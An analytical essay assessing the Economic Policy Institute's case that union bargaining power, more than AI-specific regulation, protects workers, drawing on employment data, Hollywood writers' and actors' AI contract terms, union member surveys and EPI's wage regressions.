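# The Economic Policy Institute on collective bargaining as protection for workers against AI

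## EPI's argument that employer power, not technology, is the threat

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) is a think tank in Washington, DC, that studies how economic trends and government policy affect working people in the United States. Its founders in 1986 included the economists Lester Thurow and Barry Bluestone, the writers Robert Reich and Robert Kuttner, the former labour secretary Ray Marshall, and Jeff Faux, who became its first president. The seed money came from organised labour. *The workers' think tank* (Meyerson, 2024), a history published by EPI, reports that a group of union presidents each pledged three years of support and accepted that the institute had to be free to publish results they disliked. According to EPI's *Describing EPI* page, unions supplied 27% of its funding from 2010 through 2014 and 12% in 2024, when foundations supplied 78%. Unions still fund EPI and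 benefit from its main recommendation, which is a reason to check its numbers, most of which come from federal statistics open to the public.

That recommendation is collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates with an employer on behalf of a group of workers to reach a binding contract on pay and conditions. Union density, the share of wage and salary workers who are union members, is the usual measure of union strength. Coverage also counts non-members whose jobs fall under a union contract. Bargaining power is broader than either, covering the ability of workers or employers to get the terms they want. It depends on what each side can do if the talks fail, so a nurse with three other job offers has some bargaining power even without a union.

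EPI's argument about AI is largely the one it made about technology and wages in the early 1990s. When Bill Clinton was campaigning on education as the answer to stagnant pay, EPI's economists examined federal wage surveys and found that wages were stagnant for people with four years of college too. They concluded that a "skills gap" could not explain rising inequality, and pointed to weak unions, slack job markets and trade deals.

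### The argument step by step

EPI economists Bivens and Zipperer (2024) make this argument most fully in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They begin with a choice between two models of the labour market, because they think nearly everything else follows from it.

In the competitive model, supply and demand determine wages and employment together. If one group's pay falls behind, the demand for its labor or the supply of it must have shifted, and new technology is the obvious candidate for the cause. In the model Bivens and Zipperer prefer, employers have some room to set pay. Changing jobs takes time and can mean a new commute, new childcare and perhaps a new health insurer, so a firm can pay less than its rivals without losing all its workers. Economists call this monopsony power, even where there are many employers. It means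 that a range of wages is compatible with the same number of jobs, and that a union or a minimum wage can move pay within that range. Bivens and Zipperer rely here on evidence that large minimum wage increases often have no significant effect on employment, which is hard to explain with the competitive model.

In EPI's argument, technology raises productivity, the output of an average hour of work. Higher productivity means more income to divide, but it does not determine who gets it. EPI argues that employers and the highest earners have taken most of the gain since 1979 because policymakers let the minimum wage erode, failed to protect organising, and tolerated long periods of high unemployment.

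A firm that needs fewer people per unit of output may lay some off, but mass unemployment across the economy requires total spending to fall short of what the economy could produce with nearly everyone at work. Bivens and Zipperer use the example of a hotel with rooms and staff for 50 parties that gets only 45. Governments can use budgets and interest rates to raise spending faster than technology changes what the economy can produce. Bivens and Zipperer calculate that in the five recessions before the pandemic, the growth rate of actual output fell by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the growth rate of potential output slowed by only 0.4. Those recessions came from collapsing demand, with no sign in the record of new machinery suddenly making workers unnecessary.

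EPI also cites an estimate by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons that when one sector becomes 1% more productive, employment in that sector falls by about 0.1%. Spending the extra income elsewhere adds back almost 0.1%, and cheaper inputs for other industries add nearly twice the original loss.

EPI accepts that technology can still harm workers. Employers can get effort out of people by paying them well enough that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Technology that makes monitoring cheaper can push firms to rely on it instead of good pay, which lowers wages without raising output. Bivens and Zipperer give the example of the black box in long-haul trucks, which was first used to check that drivers rested and now helps companies pay only for time spent moving cargo. The box could also prove how many unpaid hours drivers spend queuing at ports, but they argue that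 it is rarely used this way because trucking lost its strong union.

### What the historical numbers can bear

The central exhibit compares productivity growth with unemployment over each US business cycle since the Second World War.

| Cycle beginning | Productivity growth, % a year | Average unemployment, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 4.11 | 4.18 |
| 1953 | 2.37 | 4.31 |
| 1957 | 2.76 | 5.73 |
| 1960 | 3.05 | 4.77 |
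| 1969 | 2.94 | 5.24 |
| 1973 | 1.17 | 6.70 |
| 1980 | 2.24 | 7.28 |
| 1981 | 1.68 | 7.13 |
| 1990 | 2.38 | 5.58 |
| 2001 | 2.41 | 5.20 |
| 2007 | 1.45 | 6.41 |
| 2019 (unfinished) | 1.48 | 5.54 |

Unemployment tended to be lower when productivity grew faster, with a correlation of about −0.7 across the table's twelve rows. That is decent evidence against the simple fear that more output per hour means fewer jobs. It is weaker evidence that technology lowers unemployment, because causation can run the other way. Bivens and Zipperer concede in a note that long slumps slow productivity growth, because firms invest less in saving labour when it is cheap and plentiful. The table also includes no productivity growth rate above 4.11%. In early 2024, the most optimistic forecasts the two economists took seriously had AI adding about one percentage point a year to growth of 1.5%, which would bring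 it to an ordinary post-war rate. If AI adds much more than that, the table can't show how unemployment would respond.

The second piece of evidence is the college wage premium, the gap in hourly pay between workers with and without a degree after adjusting for age and other characteristics. The premium rose from 0.299 log points (roughly 35%) in 1979 to 0.488 (roughly 63%) in 2000. It then rose only slightly, to 0.513 in 2010, and was still about the same in 2023, at 0.510. Computing spread into almost every workplace during these years of little growth, so the premium should have kept climbing if computers were making graduates ever more valuable.

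This seriously weakens the old argument about skills. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because the concern now is that technology will do graduates' work and lower their wage premium rather than raise it. A flat or falling premium does not ease that concern.

A less prominent comparison in the same report may be the best support for EPI's emphasis on institutions. Among people aged 25 to 64 who finished high school but not college, the US employment rate fell from 76.7% in 2000 to 70.6% in 2022. In Germany it rose from 70.4% to 82.7%, even though both countries had the same computer technology.

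The weakness in this argument is its assumption that people will be needed for other work when technology displaces them. The offsetting gains that Autor and Salomons describe happen because demand rises in other sectors, which then hire. If AI could do much of that new work too, then however much governments raised total spending, machines would do some of the extra work, or people would do it for lower wages. Bivens and Zipperer allow that AI might break the pattern, but in 2024 they saw no evidence of it.

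### Why EPI distrusts rules aimed at one tool

Bivens and Zipperer argue that if employer power is the cause, a law against the latest technology employers use will do little to help workers. In the mid-2010s, for example, some reformers wanted to ban employers from using software that rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. They argue that a ban would have given a job to one unemployed person at the expense of another, and that employers swamped with applications would have found a different filter, such as demanding degrees for work that didn't need them.

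Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas (2024), in *Federal AI legislation*, apply the same reasoning to the AI bills then before Congress. Many would have required employers to disclose surveillance or automated decisions, but workers who can't bargain can do little with that information. A rule written for one use of AI also encourages employers to switch to another, which leaves Congress in a game of "whack-a-mole". If Congress banned productivity quotas set by algorithm, for example, a manager could still set the same quota with a stopwatch.

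EPI cites the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law on minimum wages and overtime, as its precedent. Drawing on a history by the legal scholar Kati Griffith, EPI recounts that legislators considered listing the methods employers might use to escape the law, such as piece work, commissions and work done off the premises. Congress dropped the list and adopted a broad definition of employment that could cover methods nobody had yet invented.

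Oakford and colleagues admit that the parallel is inexact, and it supports only half of what they want. The Act is a good model for drafting a law broadly, but it is direct regulation, which protects workers whether or not they have a union, so it gives no reason to prefer bargaining to regulation. Their case for bargaining depends on the point about disclosure, that legal rights need someone with the strength to use them. They ask for both, in a three-part programme that begins with easier routes to a union contract and also includes broad employment standards.

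EPI has since joined calls for AI legislation. In April 2026 it published a letter to Congress that it had led with three other groups, including the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation (Economic Policy Institute 2026). The 40 signatories wrote that workers "cannot afford to wait" for federal rules, but they too warned against a framework so narrow that it would soon be out of date.

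### EPI's position in 2026, and the data since

Nine days after that letter, EPI's own economists sounded much calmer. In notes from a webinar on 7 May, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) described its alarm level about AI and the labour market as "pretty low", "until proven otherwise". Bivens and Zipperer were not very worried about a net loss of jobs, but they were worried about churn, because the United States does so little for people whose jobs disappear. They also suspected some employers of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

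Later that month, Elise Gould and Joe Fast tested the idea that AI was behind a poor job market for new graduates. Their analysis, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, uses a composite score of each occupation's exposure to AI, with zero as the average occupation. Graduates aged 22 to 27 score 1.00, compared with −0.61 for young workers without a degree. If AI were driving the weakness, graduates should be doing visibly worse, yet unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. Gould and Fast blame weak hiring instead. A companion post from the institute shows the hiring rate back at levels last seen in 2013 and 2014, with the drop spread across industries.

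The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the records of the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the losses were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks outright.

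The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement, and they too trace the damage to reduced hiring, with little sign of more departures. They call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it predates generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the ADP sample.

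Even so, their test is better than EPI's, which compares graduates with non-graduates, two groups exposed to quite different shocks. Young non-graduates are more than twice as likely to work in leisure and hospitality, where hiring fell most, so unemployment could rise in the two groups for different reasons. Gould and Fast's comparison can rule out an AI effect large enough to outweigh everything else, but it could miss one confined to entry-level jobs in certain occupations.

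Other reviewers are similarly split. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* judges claims of harm to particular groups premature. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) supports EPI by pointing to a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers in sectors AI barely touches. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, thinks AI may explain part of the trouble for young workers. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, argues that existing federal data cannot yet settle whether AI is changing the labour market. This limit applies to EPI's reassurance as well as to warnings about AI.

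National figures for late 2026 still show no mass unemployment. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because 178,000 people left the labour force. Dean Baker, an economist who worked at EPI in its early years, told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that average growth of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to hold unemployment steady with net immigration near zero.

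Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so real pay fell even though unemployment was low. EPI can read this as a sign of how little power workers have, but it also complicates EPI's argument, which counts low unemployment as one of the main sources of that power. The unemployment rate is probably a poor measure of how hard employers are competing for workers when it falls because people stop looking for work.

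### If employers need fewer workers

The most serious objection to EPI's remedy accepts that power decides who gains from technology, but holds that AI also changes which side is stronger. Workers' power comes largely from employers' need for them, and a strike works because output stops. At a hypothetical call centre, a walkout once left nine in ten calls unanswered. If software can now handle six in ten, the same walkout costs the company less than half as much, and the union will settle for less.

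Bivens and Zipperer quote a 2021 article by the journalist Ben Casselman, who reported some economists' fear that automation after the pandemic could "erode bargaining power". They reply that a tight labour market in 2021–2023 raised the pay of young workers without degrees. This counts against the forecast for that period, but it doesn't rule out that automation can weaken workers' bargaining power. Nor does their remark that a strong truckers' union in the 1950s would have successfully refused the black box, because those truckers could stop freight from moving. Truckers negotiating over driverless trucks would not have the same leverage.

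EPI's own report describes a second way the same problem could arise. EPI writes that unionised jobs in the United States are mostly a legacy of organising done decades ago, and that few new ones appear. When technology eliminates one of these jobs, the worker usually moves to a non-union one. Union density could therefore fall even if total employment held up.

The employment data don't measure strikes, so they give only indirect evidence of how far AI has weakened workers' power to strike. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, which suggests that employers still need them and that they could still hurt an employer by walking out. Workers' position looks worse in work that AI largely automates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll study monthly, shows noticeable declines in employment among young customer service representatives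 and growth among those over 30. If the objection is right, unions should get limits on AI into contracts while their members are still hard to replace, as Hollywood's writers have begun to do.

EPI also looks beyond unions to protect workers, which somewhat weakens the objection. Oakford and colleagues call the ability to quit the greatest bargaining chip that non-union workers have. They write that macroeconomic failures "likely top the list" of policy failures behind weak wage growth, which makes sustained low unemployment at least as important as collective bargaining. They also want stronger unemployment insurance, and health and retirement benefits that don't depend on the employer. The threat to quit faces the same objection as the strike, since both work only if the employer needs the worker. Social insurance is less vulnerable to that objection because, if funded, it gives workers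 more to fall back on whether or not anyone is hiring.

In its webinar notes, the Economic Policy Institute still recommends policies that correct the imbalance of power in wage bargaining, even if a decade of rapid AI adoption brings poor results for many workers. It also suggests a possible "token tax" to slow the use of AI. EPI then considers the possibility that it is wrong about AI being a normal technology, and that AI causes unprecedented job loss and makes labour itself less valuable. In that case the owners of AI, and of the businesses it makes more productive, would gain while everyone else loses, and EPI says "Ownership has to be redistributed". Bargaining would no longer be the main remedy. It could still protect people who have jobs, but a union contract divides income between a firm and its workers, and most of the losers in this scenario would not be working for the firm. The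 notes don't include a plan for transferring ownership.

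## What union contracts have secured on AI, in Hollywood and elsewhere

If EPI is right about power, workers who have a lot of it should be able to set terms for AI. Hollywood is the best-known case. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA both struck in 2023, and both won rules on AI in their contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios.

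### What the writers and actors won in 2023

The AI clauses in the writers' contract rely mostly on definitions. A screenwriter's fee and credit depend on whether a text counts as "literary material", which only a writer can produce, and on whether the script adapts "source material" such as a novel. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that AI is not a writer under the contract, so its output is not literary material, and that unpublished AI text from a studio is not source material either. Without these definitions, a studio could generate a rough screenplay, hire someone to fix it and pay only a rewrite fee. The contract instead treats that person as the first writer.

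Studios must also tell writers when material they give them contains AI-generated text, Fortune (2023) reported. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but according to LAist the studio can't require it.

The main issue for actors was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. They struck for 118 days, by SAG-AFTRA's count. The gains SAG-AFTRA lists include informed consent and pay for the creation and use of replicas, even those of dead performers. A general release signed at the start of a job is not enough for consent. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, a producer who wants to use a replica in several episodes has to name each episode and give a reasonably specific description of the use.

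The writers' final deal did not settle whether studios could train AI on their scripts. In May 2023, John August, a screenwriter on the WGA's negotiating committee, wrote in *My history with AI* that one aim of the union's proposal was to keep writers' work out of the algorithm. In the final deal, the union only "reserves the right to assert" that such training breaches the contract or some other law (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from WGAE, the Guild's eastern branch), which left the question to a future arbitrator or court.

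The actors' contract had a gap in its coverage of synthetic performers, AI-generated figures that look like real people but not like anyone in particular. A producer who prompted an AI system with an actor's name and features needed the actor's consent if the result had a recognisable eye, ear, nose or mouth. If nobody was recognisable, the producer only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

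### What changed in 2026

The writers' new contract, which runs to May 2030, keeps the 2023 clauses and adds one on training. If a company licenses members' scripts, or productions based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The WGA's summary mentions no minimum price and no right to refuse.

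The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called that summary "fairly light" on AI. The union's priority was its health fund, which rising costs and a shrinking industry had weakened, and it expects at least $321 million in additional contributions. One drawback of leaving AI to collective bargaining is that a union has limited leverage in a round of talks, and using it on health insurance leaves less for AI. Members didn't seem to mind the tradeoff, and approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026).

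The actors got more. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | Before | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from a film's own footage, with no scan | No explicit rule | Same protections as a replica made with the actor's participation |
| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent, but pay open to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
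| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with damages for breaches |

Under that last test, producers agree that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds significant value to the film, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the two sides did not define "significant value." Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the comparison with replicas narrows the exception a lot, since the two technologies can do much the same things and only the replica requires paying an actor. That seems right, but an arbitrator may still have to decide whether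 a lower budget counts as value. The damages clause helps the union because an award can exceed what a human performer would have earned, so a studio can't assume that a breach will cost only the actor's fee.

Another new clause bears on the objection that AI weakens strikes. It bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused the work. Without that protection, producers could have put a striking actor's replica in new scenes. The clause covers only replicas, so it would not by itself stop a studio from using synthetic performers.

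On AI training, the actors won roughly the same terms as the writers, notice and a discussion. The duty applies when a producer sells a licence to an unaffiliated company for a public, commercial AI system, so it would not cover a studio training its own in-house model. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had won stronger terms from advertisers. It says its 2025 commercials contracts bar the use of performers' data for training without consent.

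Support for the actors' contract rose from 78% in 2023 to 91% in 2026, but turnout fell from 38% to 19%. The vote is poor evidence that members were happy with the AI terms in particular.

### What EPI makes of Hollywood

EPI says very little about these contracts. Bivens and Zipperer discuss the writers' deal in part of one paragraph in the conclusion to their March 2024 report. They say that it lets writers use AI as a tool and stops AI from undermining their credit. They don't mention the strikes or the actors there. They discuss the writers' contract alongside an agreement in which Microsoft promised the AFL-CIO that it would stay neutral in organising campaigns and hold future discussions about AI.

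Bivens and Zipperer fairly call the two agreements "encouraging first steps". They also say that disputes about AI have a strong chance of ending well for workers where a union is present. Two agreements can't support that claim, especially since one is mostly a promise to talk.

In EPI's September 2024 report, Oakford and colleagues take their examples from warehousing, call centres and health care, not Hollywood, and only the call centre example shows what a contract can do.

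In warehousing, handheld scanners record how fast people work, and companies use the data to set quotas and discipline workers. Oakford and colleagues cite a finding by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, that one in 15 workers at Amazon's large sites suffers a recordable injury each year. They predict that an employer is "exceedingly unlikely" to be able to fire a unionised worker for missing an unsafe quota. Amazon workers on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 but still had no contract when EPI published the report.

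The health care evidence is a survey by a union, National Nurses United. Among nurses whose employers used software to judge how sick patients were, nearly 70% said its assessment did not match their own. Nurses might want to bargain over this problem, but Oakford and colleagues report no contract that solved it.

Call centres have a longer record of such bargaining. Aurelia Glass of the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often sides with EPI on labour policy, reports that the Communications Workers of America (CWA) has spent three decades negotiating limits on monitoring at companies including AT&T and Verizon. The contracts restrict how often managers can listen to calls and how they can use recordings in discipline. Oakford and colleagues also cite Glass for contract wins in other sectors.

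EPI also relies on a study of call centres by Sean O'Brady and Virginia Doellgast, *Collective Voice and Worker Well-Being* (2021), which related union activity to workers' reports of monitoring and emotional exhaustion. Where unions were more active, managers were more likely to use monitoring for training than for punishment, and workers were more likely to think the performance metrics fair. The study also linked union engagement to less exhaustion. It is the most useful study EPI cites here because it looks at how workers fared as well as at contract terms. But the findings are correlations, and managers who are easier to deal with may both tolerate an active union and monitor people more gently.

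In its 2026 report on tripling union membership, the Economic Policy Institute widens the claim to contracts "across industries". Drawing on the AFL-CIO's technology institute, it lists four kinds of protection:

- limits on job displacement, with training for workers whose roles change;
- notice before new technology arrives, and a chance to shape how the employer uses it;
- restrictions on surveillance and on the collection and use of workers' data;
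- human oversight of decisions such as hiring and performance reviews.

EPI does not say how many contracts contain any of these clauses. Unions publicise the clauses they win but rarely the ones they drop to protect other benefits, such as pensions, so a list compiled by a union federation will make success look more common than it is. A few real examples are enough to show that such clauses are possible, but EPI's larger claim that bargaining is the best protection for workers in general depends on how often unions get these clauses and whether the clauses work.

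### What union members say about their own contracts

The best available evidence on how often union contracts include such protections is Hertel-Fernandez (2026), *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, a study for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. Because the survey sampled members rather than contracts that unions chose to advertise, it avoids much of the selection bias.

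Hertel-Fernandez asked whether members' contracts required the employer to do any of six things with electronic monitoring or automated tracking: notify workers in advance, explain how it would use the data, limit what it collected, give workers access to their data, let them correct it, and let them dispute decisions based on it. The questions were therefore about algorithmic management, the use of software to monitor, schedule, evaluate or discipline workers. They did not cover generative AI that replaces people or copies their work, which Hollywood was bargaining over.

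Thirty-eight percent of members said their contract had at least one of the six clauses. Notice was the most common, at 23%, followed by explanation at 18%. Twelve percent reported a right to correct data. Another 42% didn't know whether their contract had any of the clauses.

Only about 20% of members said their contract had no such provisions, so Hertel-Fernandez overstates the gap in writing that a majority report lacking them. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, coverage could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 18% of all members reported at least three clauses, nearly half of those who reported any, though Hertel-Fernandez describes such contracts as quite rare.

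Some of the answers are hard to explain. Among members who remembered their last negotiation, 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 23% for contracts from 2022 and 36% for those from 2024 or 2025. Newer contracts should have more of these clauses if unions were responding to the recent wave of AI, and renewals usually keep old language. The oldest group had only 158 people, so chance may have played a part, as may faulty memory. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that the survey measures what members believe is in their contracts, and nobody checked their answers against the documents.

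Members also rated two statements on a five-point scale. About half (49%) agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their job, and 14% disagreed. Fewer (38%) agreed that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology, and 34% disagreed. "Strongly disagree" was the most common of the five options for that statement. About a quarter said they understood the tools but had no influence over them.

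People who reported a clause scored higher on both statements. After controls for demographics, sector and union, the difference on a five-point scale was 0.55 points for understanding and 0.75 for input. These gaps are sizeable, but Hertel-Fernandez does not claim that the clauses caused them. A member who reads the contract and goes to meetings is more likely both to know about a clause and to feel heard. Clauses limiting data collection had no clear relationship with either answer, which is odd because they sound stronger than a duty to notify.

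The survey does not show whether the clauses worked, because Hertel-Fernandez did not ask if employers had complied or if anyone had used a clause to overturn a warning or get a quota changed. In an earlier survey, from 2024, unionised workers were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring, and 82% more likely to report that software assigned their schedules or tasks. Union members may notice the technology more because their contracts require disclosure, or their employers may use more of it.

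### Enforcement and reach

A clause on AI matters only if someone can enforce it, and a case in journalism shows that this is possible. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its contract with the PEN Guild, which represents its journalists and belongs to the NewsGuild, the main US union for news workers. Politico had introduced two AI products without the notice, bargaining and human oversight that the contract required. The case also fits EPI's point about disclosure rules, since the reporters had a union to act on theirs. But enforcement was slow. The ruling came about fifteen months after one of the products published automated summaries of the Democratic convention in August 2024.

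Hollywood's unions have advantages that most others lack. Audiences pay to see particular actors, and one association negotiates for the major studios, so a single agreement covers much of the industry. But workers in less glamorous jobs can bargain over technology too. In the Equitable Growth survey, members of the Service Employees International Union, many of them cleaners and care workers, were the most likely of the nine unions listed to report a clause, at 55%. Members with less formal education reported clauses more often than those with more. These workers mostly report a right to information, though, while Hollywood's actors can refuse consent.

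The survey also suggests that clauses are not concentrated where workers need them most. Retail and manufacturing workers report above-average monitoring, but union members in those sectors were among the least likely to report contract protections. Most US workers are not covered by a union contract.

Even a strong contract binds only the parties that signed it. The writers can require a studio to tell them when it licenses their scripts, but they have no contract with an AI company that copied those scripts without a licence. A producer outside the actors' agreement can cast a synthetic performer without asking SAG-AFTRA. EPI usually replies that union standards spread, because non-union employers improve their terms to keep staff or to keep unions out. It has decent evidence that this happens with wages, but an employer trying to keep staff has much less reason to copy a clause about training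 data, because few job applicants will ask about it.

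## Union membership figures and what EPI infers from them

About one in nine US wage and salary workers has a job covered by a union contract. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports 14.7 million union members in 2025. In 1983, the first year with comparable data, there were 17.7 million, and they made up 20.1% of wage and salary workers, twice the 2025 share.

| Sector | Members, 2024 | Members, 2025 | Covered by a contract, 2025 |
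|---|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 9.9% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Private | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Public | 32.2% | 32.9% | 36.4% |

Think tanks disagree about whether 2025 was a good year for unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* emphasises that union contracts covered 16.5 million people, 463,000 more than in 2024 and the most in 16 years. CEPR, another left-leaning think tank, titled its analysis of the same data *Union membership stagnated in 2025*. The Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of unions, points out that the private-sector rate did not change.

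Total employment grew too, so the extra members barely changed union density, which the bureau calls "little changed". A government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting the October data, but that gap doesn't explain the increase in membership. EPI recalculated 2024 without October and still found a gain of 439,000 members.

Union membership is low in much of the office work that AI can already do, though this comparison is rough because the bureau doesn't rate occupations by exposure to AI. The membership rate is 3.7% in computer and mathematical occupations, 1.2% in insurance and 0.8% in finance. It is higher in office and administrative support, at 8.7%, and in film and sound recording, at 11.0%. Teachers and librarians, who also work largely with words, are among the most unionised workers in the country, at 32.5%.

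### How many workers want a union

EPI argues that low union density hides a large unmet demand for unions. It cites a survey in which 43% of non-union workers said they would vote for a union, and applies that share to the 130.2 million workers without union representation in 2025 to get 56 million people. In its July 2026 report on tripling membership, EPI adds that density would rise to 48.7% if they all unionised, which is the current 10% plus 43% of the other 90%.

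The 43% is based on a fairly small sample of 521 non-union respondents. EPI's notes cite *The Rise of the 'Union Curious'*, which John Ahlquist, Jake Grumbach and Thomas Kochan wrote for the Economic Policy Institute in 2024. They took the figure from *Bridging the Gap* (Díaz-Linhart, Minster and colleagues, 2023), a study of job quality that recruited people through the online survey platform Prolific. MIT Sloan, where several of the researchers worked, describes the study's samples as nationally representative. Even a random sample of 521 would have a margin of error of about four points, which puts the total between 50 and 62 million.

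Other surveys give lower figures. *What's the Problem?*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, found that 35% of non-union workers would vote for a union, 31% would vote against and 34% were undecided. Ahlquist and his co-authors surveyed 2,012 non-union workers in five low-wage industries in 2022 and found support among just over 40% of those aged 30 or under and 32% of older workers.

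Estimates of how many workers want a union depend heavily on whether surveys let people answer "don't know". For 2024, the Economic Policy Institute had claimed 61.7 million would-be union members, using 48% from a 2017 survey that didn't offer that option. Its move to 43% was therefore an improvement. EPI compares the 43% with 27% in 1977 and 31% in 1994, but Ahlquist and his co-authors are more confident that opposition has fallen than that support has risen. In three of the four most recent surveys they examined, "don't know" was the most common answer. When they asked some of the undecided workers in their own survey which way they leaned, over 80% said they were truly unsure.

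EPI also overstates what the respondents said, which was how they would vote in a union election held today. EPI's February report says that they "wanted union representation but were unable to get it", though the question doesn't establish whether anyone had tried. EPI's September fact sheet, *Unions are extremely popular*, says in its title that 56 million workers "would join a union if they could". Asking about joining can produce a very different answer. My Central Oregon's *Labor unions reach highest level of approval in US since 1965* reported a 2022 Gallup poll in which 58% were not interested at all in joining, and only about one non-union worker in ten was extremely interested.

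National support also doesn't translate directly into union density, because unions win or lose one workplace at a time. If the 43% were spread evenly across workplaces and everyone else voted no, unions would lose every election. If the undecided didn't vote, unions could win most elections, and the contracts would also cover people who had voted no. Organisers usually want signed cards from at least 70% of a workforce before they go public, because support can fall once the employer campaigns against the union.

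A survey like this is better at showing where support is concentrated. In the 2022 survey, a worker who reported four problems on the job, such as underpayment or harassment, had a 60% chance of supporting a union, compared with 30% for a worker who reported none. Dongwoo Park, a co-author of the Prolific study, writes in Marxist Sociology Blog's *What constitutes a quality job* (2025) that interest in unions rose with the gap between the say workers had and the say they thought they should have. The gap mattered mainly for pay and working conditions, and much less for business strategy. A campaign about AI would probably win more votes by promising limits on monitoring than by promising a say in which products the company builds.

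Union organising has not kept pace with unions' popularity. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, calculates in *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026) that union filings are on course to end 2026 about 22% below their 2024 peak. EPI can fairly blame weak labour law and hostile employers for some of this, but the law can't be the only obstacle. In *Will labor’s surging popularity result in new union members* (2024), Equitable Growth expected unmet demand for union membership among public-sector workers to be concentrated in states with formidable barriers to unions, but found the opposite.

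### What tripling membership would do to wages

EPI's 2026 report estimates what would happen to pay if density rose to 30%, roughly its 1950s peak. The Economic Policy Institute uses a regression on annual data for each state from 1979 to 2019. In simplified form, it is:

log of median wage = 0.724 × union density + controls + a constant for each state + a constant for each year

EPI's coefficient on union density is 0.724, with density measured as a fraction, so a 10-point increase in density is associated with a median wage about 7.2% higher. A 20-point increase is associated with a 14.5% higher wage, which would raise the 2025 median from $25.67 to $29.39 an hour, or by over $7,700 a year for a full-time worker. The coefficient's standard error is 0.191, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 22% for the 20-point estimate. EPI reports the standard error in its appendix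 but gives only the 14.5% figure in its summary.

The state constants matter because some states have always had both high wages and strong unions. With them, EPI in effect compares each state with itself over time, after removing national shocks such as recessions. It also controls for the minimum wage, unemployment, the age, race and education of the workforce, and the shares of workers in the public sector and a few broad industries.

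These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish that unions caused the difference. The closure of a well-paid unionised car plant, for example, can lower both union density and the median wage. EPI controls for manufacturing's share of a state's jobs, but not for the type of manufacturing, such as building cars or processing chickens. EPI also moves quickly from saying that wages "are" higher where density is higher to saying that they "would rise" if density did.

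As outside evidence of a causal effect, EPI cites work by Henry Farber and colleagues on unions and inequality over the twentieth century, and an estimate by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd that union decline explains 37% of the growth in the gap between high-paid and median male workers from 1979 to 2017. More than half of that effect came from non-union employers, who faced less pressure to raise pay. These studies make it likely that density affects wages, but they don't confirm the size of EPI's coefficient.

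EPI estimates that workers with a union contract earn 12.8% more than similar workers without one. Giving that premium to another 20% of the workforce would raise average pay by only about 2.6%. This suggests that most of the 14.5% would have to come from raises at non-union firms, though the comparison is crude because medians and averages can move differently.

EPI also uses a period when union density mostly fell to predict how wages would recover if density rose. Wages may not rise with density as much as they fell with it, especially if employers can now respond to a wage demand by automating some of the work. A density of 30% is within the range of the data, since EPI's figures imply that Michigan's was about 37% in 1979.

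EPI uses the same 14.5% to calculate that tripling membership would "shift" $1.2 trillion a year to the bottom 80% of workers. The regression does not show where that money would come from. It could come out of profits and executive salaries, as EPI expects, or partly out of higher prices.

### A check on EPI's estimate

EPI also ran a version of the regression in which the effect of density can change at 15%. An extra percentage point of density is associated with a 0.2% higher median wage below that level and a 0.9% higher median wage above it. EPI's explanation is that unions need a certain scale before they influence pay at other firms.

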